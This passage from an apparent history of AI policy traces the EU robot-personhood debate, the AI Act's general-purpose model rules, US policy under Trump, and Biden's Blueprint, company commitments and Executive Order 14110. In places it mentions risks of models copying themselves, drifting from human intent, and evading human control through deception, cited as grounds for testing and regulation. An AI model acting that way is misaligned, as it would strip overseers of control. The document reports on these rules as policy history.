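Objections began well before the vote. In June 2016 an official of the VDMA, the German association of machinery makers, told Reuters that such a legal framework might come in 50 years but not in 10. That autumn the French law lecturer Nathalie Nevejans advised against legal personality for robots in a study that the legal affairs committee itself had commissioned. In 2017 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars argued that companies could use artificial persons to escape liability. In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in AI, robotics,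 law and ethics wrote to the Commission to oppose the idea. They thought it was based on an overestimate of what robots could do and drew too much on science fiction.

The vote on deleting the option divided members of the same party. German Christian Democrats voted 16 to 12 for deletion and Italian Social Democrats 17 to 4, according to Parltrack's breakdown.

The critics' view prevailed. In November 2019 a group of experts advising the Commission on liability concluded that legal personality was unnecessary, because existing people and companies could be responsible for any harm. Parliament changed its position in October 2020, when it declared in a resolution on AI liability, drafted by Axel Voss, that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience.

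The dispute had little to do with long-term risk. Electronic personhood was a way to arrange compensation for damage, which depends on working courts and a robot that people can still identify and control. But the dispute made Delvaux's report famous, mistakenly, as a call for robot rights. Few people who heard of it that way would have learned that its first draft contained a warning about human survival.

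### The Commission's reply and the 2018 strategy

The Commission formally replied to Parliament in 2017, but it reviewed the 1985 liability directive instead of proposing the directive on robotics. One reason for caution was that other rules already covered robots. In its account of the response to the Legal Affairs Committee's request, *The Parliament Magazine* pointed to existing directives on machinery and general product safety, and to planned legislation on medical devices.

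The Commission published its own strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018. It aimed to increase investment, prepare for changes in work and society, and provide an ethical and legal framework. The Commission wanted public and private investment in AI to reach at least €20 billion between 2018 and the end of 2020. It also promised ethics guidelines on matters such as the future of work, fairness, safety and transparency, which were similar to those in the October report.

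The Commission could have reached that list without reading anything from Washington, since many companies, academics and governments were discussing the same subjects by 2018. It also feared falling behind the United States and China, an economic motive that was absent from Delvaux's work.

### The dispute over the 2019 guidelines

The Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 to write the guidelines. Its 52 members came from companies, universities and campaign groups. One was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Price's Cambridge centre, so at least one member was certain to raise long-term concerns.

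Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning researcher, were responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The candidates included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand or control. Metzinger wrote in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that members from industry objected to the phrase "red lines" and that the group replaced it with "critical concerns". He called the result "ethics washing". Metzinger was on the losing side of the dispute, but the group's draft of December 2018 also acknowledged that members had not agreed on how serious the concerns were.

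The final guidelines of April 2019 contain a short passage on longer-term concerns. The group wrote that such concerns were uncertain but could have a very large impact, and should therefore be reassessed regularly. It added in a note that some people would include general AI and superintelligence among them, while many others think these are unrealistic.

This is close to the White House's 2016 position, except that the group did not say who should reassess. The guidelines' seven main requirements cover human oversight, safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. A developer could follow all seven without considering superintelligence, although the requirement for human oversight would be relevant to it.

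### From risky uses to powerful models

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal divided AI systems by use. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring and policing. People would have to be told when they were dealing with a chatbot, and most other systems would face no new obligations.

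Some of Delvaux's ideas reappeared in the proposal. Providers would have to register many high-risk systems in an EU database. High-risk systems would have to keep logs, much like the "black box" Parliament had wanted in advanced robots, and the people overseeing them would need a way to interrupt them, such as a stop button. But the 2017 resolution probably had at most an indirect influence, because registers, logs and stop buttons were already familiar in product safety, and the Commission credited Parliament's resolutions of October 2020 and the expert group's guidelines. The proposal also covered software without a physical body, which Delvaux's definition had mostly left out.

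Fairness therefore became a set of binding duties in EU law. Unlike the White House's 2016 recommendations, these duties would also apply to private employers and lenders.

Sorting systems by their use works badly for general-purpose models, because a developer may not know how a customer will use them. The 2021 proposal had no rules specifically for such models. That summer, the Future of Life Institute asked the EU to cover them, and governments added general-purpose AI to their drafts from November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the subject became one of the main points of dispute over the law.

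Politicians also began to discuss extinction again. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoting a statement by researchers and company heads, told Parliament that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Less than seven years earlier, the legal affairs committee had removed a much milder sentence.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the underlying models with codes of conduct. They were worried about European developers such as the French company Mistral. Negotiators for Parliament and the governments reached a deal on 8 December that kept binding rules and divided them into two levels:

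- Providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.
- Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A chip that performs 10^15 calculations a second would need about 317 years to do this, but 10,000 of them working together would need less than 12 days. The threshold is easy to check and does not require agreement on what general AI is, but it is a poor measure of danger because developers learn to get more ability out of the same amount of computing. The law lets the Commission change the threshold and add individual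 models to the list of those that pose systemic risk.

The final law's stated reasons for these rules include models that copy themselves or train other models, and problems in keeping AI under control and aligned with what people intend. Voss had cut this concern from Delvaux's recital, but the final law includes it and gives companies related duties. As of December 2026, the AI Act's bans and its rules for general-purpose models are in force, and since August the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

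Parliament's original request led to less. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in September 2022, more than five years after the vote, and abandoned it in 2025. A new version of the 1985 directive, which treats software as a product, covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It deals with part of the problem that Delvaux's working group took up almost 12 years before that date.

### The three approaches compared

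| | United States | Britain | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risk | Little impact on current policy; watch for milestones; research on self-improving systems | A quoted warning, but no recommendation about it; a commission that could advise on limits | Survival of the species in the draft; one general sentence and a request for research in the resolution |
| Accidents | Existing regulators, shared data and better safety engineering | Better ways to verify systems; too soon for sector-wide rules | Liability law, insurance, a register and voluntary off switches |
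| Fairness | Testing of systems that federal agencies use or pay for | Concern about bias and unexplained decisions; principles left to the commission | Reasons for any AI-assisted decision with a substantial effect on someone |
| Jobs | Training, support for people who lose work, higher minimum wage | Training and an overdue Digital Strategy | Monitoring and digital skills; basic income and robot tax voted out |

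In their 2017 comparison, Cath and colleagues thought all three reports dealt adequately with a range of ethical, social and economic questions. Their main criticism was that none offered an overall political vision or a long-term strategy for what they called a "good AI society".

They wanted a "long-term" strategy in which governments would say what kind of society AI should help to create and who should be responsible for getting there. Such a strategy did not have to address superintelligence, and preparing for superintelligence would not be enough to provide one.

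By that definition, the criticism is mostly fair. The White House mainly wanted more AI with fewer accidents and less bias, and the Commons committee left the larger questions to a commission that was never set up. The European text comes closest to a vision because it invokes dignity, autonomy and justice, but it applies these values mainly to robots. All three did include some forward-looking parts of a strategy, though nobody had combined them. The research plan proposed long-term investment, the British commission was to be permanent, and Parliament wanted a law that would last 10 to 15 years.

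The comparison is a less reliable guide to what the European Parliament decided, because Cath and colleagues used Delvaux's draft. That draft still contained the warning about survival and the fears about mass job losses, and Parliament removed both. On these two subjects, the adopted text is more cautious than the American documents. The White House at least explained why it gave superintelligence little weight, and it proposed funding help for workers who lost their jobs to machines.

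## American policy from 2017 to 2020

The officials mainly responsible for the October report left the White House with Obama in January 2017, a little over three months after publishing it. Their successors kept the report's preference for light regulation and its support for research. But they made American leadership in AI the main aim of policy and paid little attention to fairness until 2020.

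### The handover

Obama's science staff had almost no contact with the people replacing them, according to CBS News' *Donald Trump's science office is a ghost town*. Holdren said that one member of the transition team visited OSTP for an hour a week before the inauguration. His staff handed over a transition book of more than 100 chapters and "never heard a peep back".

Felten and Lyons had worked for the US chief technology officer. By April 2017 hardly any of that office's 24 staff remained, according to The New Republic's *Can the White House Office of Science Survive Trump?*. Futurism's *Reports Say White House Science Division is Currently Unstaffed* noted that the president had also stopped receiving daily memos on science policy, which had covered subjects such as the regulation of machine learning.

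OSTP as a whole shrank from 135 people under Obama to 45 in late 2017. A White House official defended the smaller office by saying it had usually employed 50 to 60 policy experts before Obama, according to Outside the Beltway's *White House Science Policy Office Basically Shut Down (See Update)*. The staff of 45 was below even that range. The office also had no director until the Senate confirmed Kelvin Droegemeier, an atmospheric scientist, in January 2019. The vacancy was the longest in the office's history, according to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Science and Technology Policy*.

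The NSTC's machine-learning subcommittee formally still existed, but the official who confirmed this to CBS News mentioned only one policy lead working on the subject, "who does a lot of data work". Very few of Trump's staff were there in 2017 to read the October report, and there is little evidence that they considered its advice and rejected it.

### Mnuchin and the robots

The new administration's first well-known statement on AI came from Treasury secretary Steven Mnuchin in an interview on 24 March 2017. He said that technology able to displace workers was "50 to 100 more years" away and "not even on my radar screen", according to Engadget's *Treasury secretary doesn't see AI as a threat to jobs* (2017). He did not count self-driving cars as AI, because they used "real technology we have today".

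He corrected himself in May before the House Ways and Means Committee. Axios, the news site that had interviewed him, reported that he explained he had been thinking of something "kind of like R2D2 in Star Wars". He said that robots and self-driving cars were a different matter and that workers needed to prepare for them.

The correction shows that Mnuchin had first used "AI" to mean something like general AI, and 50 to 100 years was within the range of expert estimates for its arrival. But the December report was about much nearer technology, such as self-driving vehicles. He would have avoided the mistake if he had used the October report's distinction between narrow and general AI.

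### China's plan

*A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (China's State Council, 2017) set out China's national AI strategy in July 2017. The government aimed for China to match the world's leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It wanted the core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion in 2030, or about 21 percent a year.

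Some observers have suggested that the plan drew on the Obama administration's reports. The timing fits, since the plan came out nine months after the reports. The State Council also wrote that the major developed countries were hurrying to introduce AI strategies, and the plan covered several of the same subjects as the reports, including basic research, changes in employment, privacy and the law.

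The evidence that the Chinese plan borrowed from the American reports is weak, though. The State Council's remark about other countries does not name the United States. The plan cites an earlier Chinese three-year programme on AI from May 2016, before the American reports existed. AlphaGo's defeat of Ke Jie, China's best Go player, in May 2017 had given Chinese officials another reason to act. Much of the plan has no American counterpart, such as its industrial targets and the hope that AI would detect "group cognition and psychological changes" to help maintain social stability. The American reports may have added to the sense of urgency, but they probably supplied little of the plan's content.

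The State Council wanted China to be able to assess and control AI's security risks by 2025. The White House's October report was less specific about safety in this respect, setting no date for a mature field of safety engineering.

The plan's effect on Washington is easier to see. A former OSTP official told CBS News that experts were comparing the situation to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. Within two years, competition was central to American policy.

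### Leadership as the new aim

*Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the Trump administration at first said it did not intend to write a national plan for AI. The administration softened this position in May 2018, when it invited more than 100 officials, academics, laboratory heads and business leaders to a summit on AI in American industry. This consultation was narrower than Obama's, which had been open to the public.

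Michael Kratsios, the deputy chief technology officer and a former chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel, hosted the White House's 2018 summit on AI. In his speech, printed in *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, 2018), he said that the administration was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts". He said it would not try to solve problems that did not exist or accept "international commitments rooted in fear of worst-case scenarios".

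Kratsios did not say which beasts he meant. He may have been thinking of superintelligence, but his examples were about ordinary regulation. He correctly pointed out that the government had not regulated flight before the Wright brothers took off, but Congress did regulate civil aviation in 1926, partly because the industry wanted federal safety rules to win passengers' trust. AI was also already in use by 2018. According to the same summary, regulators had just approved an AI device that diagnoses an eye disease.

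On jobs, Kratsios was closer to Obama's staff than Mnuchin had been. He called some displacement "inevitable" and said the government could not "sit idle" and wait for the market to deal with it. His remedies were apprenticeships, grants for short retraining courses and at least $200 million a year for science and computing education. These resembled the December report's proposals on education and training, but with far less money. The report's proposals for supporting workers who lost their jobs were dropped.

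Kratsios also announced the Select Committee on AI, whose main job was to coordinate research. The White House said federal spending on unclassified AI research had grown by more than 40 percent since 2015, which would put it at just over $1.5 billion, though part of that growth came under Obama.

On 11 February 2019 Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2019). He told agencies to treat AI research as a priority, open more government data to researchers, help develop technical standards and train workers. The order also called for a plan, which could be secret, to protect America's advantage from "strategic competitors and foreign adversaries", but did not name China.

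The order did not provide any money either. Agencies were to budget whatever amount was "appropriate for this prioritization". The order defines artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which is circular and excludes anything a private company does on its own.

In May 2019 the United States and other OECD members adopted principles for trustworthy AI. The principles were not binding, so they did not conflict with what Kratsios had said about international commitments. A year later the administration joined the Global Partnership on AI, after at first refusing for fear that the group's focus on ethics would slow innovation. Roberts and colleagues attribute the change mainly to a wish to counter China.

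Three measures followed in the last months of Trump's term. The White House budget office issued guidance on regulating AI in November 2020. In December, Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on the government's own use of AI. The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill. Trump had vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, but Congress overrode the veto.

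| Measure | Safety | Fairness | Jobs | Long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, May 2018 | Mostly one of AI's benefits | Not among the main points | Apprenticeships and retraining | No commitments based on fear of worst cases |
| Select Committee, 2018 | Not a listed function | Not a listed function | Discussed training people for AI work | Not a listed function |
| Executive Order 13859, 2019 | Safe testing; standards that resist attack | Civil liberties and privacy, but not bias | Training, with a preference for American citizens | Not mentioned |
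| OECD principles, 2019 | Safety throughout a system's life | Fairness and human rights | A fair transition for workers | Not mentioned separately |
| Budget office guidance, 2020 | Compare AI's risks with those of doing without it | Compare discrimination with existing practice | Costs and benefits for different groups | Covers narrow AI, but warns of goals that diverge from human intent |
| Executive Order 13960, 2020 | Testing, monitoring and a way to deactivate systems | Compliance with civil rights law | Recruiting AI experts into government | Not mentioned separately |
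| National AI Initiative Act, 2021 | Trustworthy AI; a voluntary framework for managing risk | Advice on bias in law enforcement | A study of AI's effects on the workforce | Not mentioned separately |

Fairness and safety became more prominent over the period, while long-term risk stayed almost absent. The Act's definition of AI, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, is almost the same as the OECD's. It covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The definition includes systems of any ability, but it assumes that a machine's objectives will be the ones people intended. Bostrom and Soares worried that they might not be.

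### Regulation in 2016 and 2020

The Obama and Trump administrations were most alike in their advice on regulation. Trump's 2019 order gave the budget office 180 days to tell agencies how to approach private uses of AI. The office's director, Russell Vought, issued a draft in January 2020 and the final version, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), on 17 November, more than 15 months after the deadline.

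In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council advised officials to weigh the risks that AI removes against those it adds, to start from existing rules, and to look for ways to lower the cost of any new ones. Vought's guidance includes all three ideas, along with the October report's preference for rules that specify how well a product must perform instead of how to build it.

But Vought went further on each. He wrote that if an AI application lessened a risk that would otherwise exist, regulations "presumably should permit that application". Suppose a self-driving car is 10 percent safer than a human driver, and one cheap extra sensor would make it 50 percent safer. An official following the 2016 advice could ask for the sensor, but under the 2020 guidance the official would first have to explain why the car should not go on sale without it.

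The council had wanted lower costs only where this did not harm safety or fair competition. Vought told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard". Since hardly anyone would defend an impossible standard, the instruction mainly signalled that the budget office, which reviews major regulations, would be sceptical of new ones. The final version of this passage added a reason: excessive caution could undermine America's position as the global leader in AI.

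The council wanted technical experts in senior positions at regulators, while Vought told agencies to prefer standards that industry helps to write, and to consider relying on private certification before proposing rules of their own. He also suggested that agencies could sometimes use their powers against burdensome state laws.

The 2020 guidance on fairness was broader in one way than the 2016 recommendations, which had left out discrimination by private companies' systems. Vought asked regulators to consider this discrimination and compare it with the discrimination in existing processes, so a biased hiring program could look acceptable if the managers it replaced were more biased.

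Both texts were about narrow AI. A sentence in Vought's draft of the second excluded "more theoretical" general AI from the guidance's scope, including systems able to improve their own general abilities. The final version still focuses on narrow AI but omits that sentence. Vought gave no reason for the change. OpenAI published GPT-3 between the draft and the final version, but there is no evidence that this prompted the omission.

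An appendix to the final guidance comes closer to the long-term debate. In it, Vought warned that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent", which is the problem of value alignment. He also told agencies to consider what "capability control methods" were available when a high-risk system failed. Bostrom had used that phrase in *Superintelligence* for ways to limit what a dangerous machine can do. The drafters may have taken it from the book or picked it up elsewhere.

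The guidance would also have allowed regulators to take unlikely disasters seriously. Under one of its tests, harm is unacceptable if the expected costs exceed the expected benefits. An expected cost is the size of a loss times its probability, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss counts as $100 million. But agencies were to apply this test to narrow AI, where losses on that scale are hardest to imagine.

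Officials in 2016 and 2020 were probably applying the same older tradition to a new technology, so these similarities do not show that Vought's staff used the October report. An executive order that President Clinton signed in 1993 has required American regulators to weigh costs and benefits, and Obama reaffirmed that approach in a 2011 order. Vought's footnotes cite both orders, and even a 2010 memo by Holdren on scientific integrity, but not the October report.

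The guidance had little time to take effect. Agencies' plans for following it were due in May 2021, four months into Biden's term. That August, the Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021) said only that the department had "no information" to report.

### What became of the 23 recommendations

The table shows the status of each 2016 recommendation in January 2021. "Dropped" means there was no public sign that anyone followed it up, and "untraceable" means any progress would be very hard to connect with the report.

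| Outcome | Recommendations | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out | 2, 4, 9, 13, 15, 22 | Open data; a network of federal AI staff; rules for cars and drones; research funding; the December report; cybersecurity |
| Changed | 3, 5–7, 11, 14, 16, 20, 21 | Agencies' ability to use AI; technical experts; sharing of vehicle data; watching other countries; training AI specialists; fair federal decisions; international cooperation |
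| Dropped | 10, 12, 17, 23 | Reports on milestones; industry updates on milestones; grant terms; a single policy on autonomous weapons |
| Untraceable | 1, 8, 18, 19 | Socially useful AI; air traffic control; ethics teaching; safety engineering |

Six of the 23 recommendations were carried out, a respectable number, but most of the six are weak evidence of influence. Obama's own staff completed one of them, the December report. Any government worried about China would have funded AI research and tried to protect AI systems from attack.

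Recommendation 4 is the best example of a part of the plan that seems to have survived the change of president. In it, the National Science and Technology Council asked its machine-learning subcommittee to build a "community of practice" for people working on AI across government. In 2018 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy repeated the phrase, writing that the subcommittee would "continue to serve as community of practice for Federal AI researchers".

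Several of the changed recommendations reflect the new framing. In 2016 the council asked for a study of how to increase the "size, quality, and diversity" of the AI workforce. In his 2019 order, Trump instead asked for advice on education and training "that focus on American citizens". The council had also wanted the government to watch AI in other countries for signs of approaching milestones, but officials under Trump watched China mainly to see which country was ahead.

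The Department of Transportation kept revising its policy on self-driving cars, as the council had asked, but made it less demanding. The 2017 version cut the safety assessment from 15 points to 12 and left out privacy and ethics. It also shortened the heading "data recording and sharing" to "data recording", although sharing data was the purpose of Recommendation 7.

Federal policy did not address the subject of Recommendation 16, fair decisions by federal agencies, until Executive Order 13960 four years later. In it, Trump told civilian agencies to make sure that their AI was lawful, accurate, understandable and regularly tested, and to publish lists of how they used it. The order was stronger than the council's request to take "extra care" because outsiders could check whether an agency had published its list. But it did not define fairness any better than the October report had, and it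 did not cover the state and local systems in Recommendation 17. It also included steps to bring in outside experts and move skilled staff between agencies, much as Recommendation 6 had proposed. These experts were to help agencies use AI, whereas the main purpose in 2016 had been to help agencies regulate it.

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, including that systems should be traceable and governable. The principles applied to only one department, so they were not the government-wide weapons policy in Recommendation 23.

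### The people who carried on

Lynne Parker, who had co-chaired the research plan's task force, was the strongest personal link between the administrations. She joined Trump's OSTP in 2018, became deputy chief technology officer, then the first director of the office that the National AI Initiative Act created, and stayed into Biden's term. Her task force's plan also survived the change of administration, though the October report mostly did not. France Córdova, whom Obama had appointed to run the National Science Foundation, stayed on under Trump and co-chaired his Select Committee.

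In October 2017 Terah Lyons, who had worked on AI in the Obama White House, became the first executive director of the Partnership on AI. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had founded the partnership a year earlier to discuss responsible uses of the technology. By November 2018 the National Science Foundation was working with it on AI's social effects, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018). The White House had lost its staff on the subject, and the government returned to it partly through an organization that one of them now ran. Felten returned to Princeton and in 2018 joined the federal board that oversees privacy and civil liberties in counterterrorism.

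Jason Matheny, Parker's co-chair in 2016, left IARPA in 2018 and founded a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, with money from Open Philanthropy. He and Andrew Moore, who had spoken about testing at the 2016 Pittsburgh workshop, both served on the National Security Commission on AI. Matheny joined Biden's White House in 2021.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. Its final report of March 2021 was mostly about staying ahead of China, but the commissioners also wrote that progress towards more general AI could bring sudden leaps in ability and new risks. They advised the government to monitor advances and invest in keeping AI systems aligned with American goals and values.

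This was close to what the council had recommended in 2016, and like the council, the commissioners did not say which advances should prompt action. Matheny's presence may explain why the subject came up. But by then the commissioners had a recent example of a more general system, GPT-3.

### The case for light regulation

Kratsios defended the administration's approach by arguing that rules written in advance could not keep up with the technology, and that strict rules would drive innovation abroad rather than stop it. He complained that American rules banned the kind of drone deliveries that were saving lives in Rwanda. Vought added that existing law applied to AI, and that agencies should count the harm people suffer when a useful system is unavailable.

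Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* praised the 2020 guidance as reasoned and its scope as reasonable, but raised concerns about its long-term effect on regulation. Roberts and colleagues were much more critical, and saw Trump's policy as continuing the "laissez-faire approach" of the 2016 reports, which had described the government's role as supporting innovation and regulating minimally. In their view, this let companies put their own interests above the public's, for example by adopting ethical principles for show. They called the American approach inadequate and the EU's "ethically superior", but accepted that European rules might slow innovation.

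They compared AI companies with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and with the airline industry before two Boeing 737 crashes. The second comparison supports their case less than it seems to, because aviation already had detailed rules and a powerful regulator, which had let Boeing do much of its own safety checking. The crashes show that a regulator needs enough experts to check a company's work. The council had recommended such expertise in 2016, but Vought's guidance gave it less weight.

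Another example from Roberts and colleagues partly supports Vought. In April 2021 the Federal Trade Commission announced that its existing ban on unfair practices covered the sale or use of racially biased algorithms. Existing law could therefore cover some new harms, but only if an agency was willing to say so, and Roberts and colleagues found few others that did. San Francisco stopped its own government from using facial recognition and Portland restricted private companies too, so people's protection depended on where they lived.

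## American policy from 2021 to 2023

Biden's staff focused first on fairness, and their main publication on AI before ChatGPT's release was about civil rights. One of its authors later became a prominent critic of people who worry that AI could cause human extinction. During 2023 the White House also took up the safety of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. Biden issued an executive order that October covering both fairness and frontier model safety.

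### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) came out on 4 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT. OSTP set out five principles:

- Developers should test systems before use, monitor them afterwards and be ready to withdraw them.
- Algorithms should not discriminate, and developers should check for this before and after release.
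- Systems should collect only the data they need, and people should have a say in how others use data about them.
- People should know when a system is affecting them and get an explanation of the outcome.
- People should be able to reach a human being who can fix mistakes and, where appropriate, opt out of the system.

Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) announced the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in a post of the same name. They wrote that the Blueprint was for people such as fathers whom police had wrongly arrested because of face recognition. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, was OSTP's deputy director for science and society. Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, another co-author of the Blueprint, were computer scientists who had studied how to measure discrimination by algorithms.

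OSTP consulted for a year. Its formal request for information covered only biometric technology, such as face recognition, but officials also held two listening sessions with more than 300 participants and met companies, unions and civil rights groups.

The principles apply to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. They cover a simple formula that decides who gets unemployment benefits, but not a chess program, however well it plays. This scope meant that OSTP did not have to define AI, but also that the scrutiny a model should get did not depend on its general ability.

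The Blueprint created no new legal rights, so the wrongly arrested fathers could not rely on it in court. OSTP called it "non-binding" and wrote that it did not constitute government policy. OSTP also acknowledged that police and security agencies might need exceptions.

### What the Blueprint owed to 2016

The October report's fairness chapter covers many of the same issues, but OSTP did not cite it. The Blueprint's endnotes do cite the White House's May 2016 report on big data and civil rights. The October report had also built on that report, as ZwillGen's *White House Embraces Artificial Intelligence, But Urges Caution in Its Use* (2016) noted at the time. This common source explains the resemblance at least as well as direct borrowing does.

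By 2022 OSTP also had much better evidence of bias. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council had warned that a hiring program could learn to favour applicants who resembled existing staff. OSTP could now cite a real hiring program that had marked down CVs containing the word "women's". It also cited a program used at more than 500 universities, which labelled black students a high dropout risk up to four times as often as similar white students.

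The October 2016 report never defined fairness. In the Blueprint, OSTP asked developers to check both whether a score means the same thing for each group and how often it is wrong about each, to record any disparity they found, and to justify continuing to use the system. Asking for both checks makes it harder for a developer to report only the favorable result, though it doesn't settle which check matters more. The Blueprint also covers private employers and lenders, whom the 2016 recommendations left out.

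### The risk management framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Michael Garris had worked when he co-chaired the 2016 subcommittee, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Congress had asked for it two years earlier in the National AI Initiative Act. It is a voluntary guide that divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: decide who in the organisation is responsible for AI risks.
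- Map: work out where a system will operate and whom it could harm.
- Measure: test the system and track the risks.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

NIST did not say how much risk is acceptable, but it advised organisations that if a system posed catastrophic risks, they should safely stop developing or using it until they could manage those risks. Most of the framework applies equally to a biased loan program and a dangerous chatbot, so it suited both of the administration's concerns. In the Blueprint, OSTP had already pointed readers to the framework.

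### The warnings of spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed the letter. No major laboratory announced a pause.

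On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two of DeepMind's founders signed the statement, although the company had left superintelligence out of its 2016 response to the White House.

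In early May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of AI companies, and Biden told them they had a responsibility to make their products safe. On 16 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license the most capable models.

### What companies promised in July

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The most important is a promise of "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The companies would test for bias and check whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, find weaknesses in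 software, control physical equipment or copy itself.

The companies also agreed to work towards sharing information with governments about dangerous or unexpected AI abilities, to develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound, and to guard the weights of unreleased models. Anyone who obtained these weights, which are the numbers that training produces, could run a copy of the model.

The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and everything else already released. The testing promise therefore covered no product on the market when the companies signed it. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) noted that many AI companies already did red-teaming, so the promise was also easy to make.

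In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre welcomed the commitments but said they had to lead to binding rules. The administration publicly agreed when eight more companies joined in September. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), it called the commitments a bridge to government action and said it was developing an executive order.

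### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), begins with eight principles, the first of which is safety and security.

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. He used it only to demand information. Critics complained that Congress had not written the Act for this purpose. A more basic weakness was that the next president could revoke his executive order.

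Biden first defined the models that concerned him. A "dual-use foundation model" is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of internal settings that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. He gave three examples:

- helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
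- automating powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control through deception

In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council called the loss of control to machines a "dystopian vision". In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by the risk that they could evade human control through deception.

A company cannot be sure that a model meets this definition until it has trained and tested the model. Biden therefore used computing power as a temporary substitute until the Commerce Department set better criteria. The reporting rules covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, because a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen.

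The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the general threshold. So, as in July, the rules were for the next generation of models. The EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on that December, sets a threshold one-tenth as high.

Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second on AI training. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, or in 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. The government would therefore learn about any single site with enough computing power to train a reportable model in about a month.

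Companies that were developing such a model, or showed an intention to, had to tell the government about:

- their training plans, and how they were protecting the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were protecting them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer

Biden's order gave NIST 270 days to write guidance on testing. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on their models for dangers including help with biological weapons, hacking and self-replication. The order did not require them to run those tests, so a careless company could have had less to report than a careful one. It also gave officials no power to stop a release because of the results.

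Another safety provision directed the Department of Energy to build tools for testing whether AI could contribute to nuclear, biological and similar threats. The tools had to work for near-term improvements on existing systems. Under a separate emergency powers law, the Commerce Department was to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

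The Commerce Department had begun to demand reports by late January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule.

### From a request to a duty

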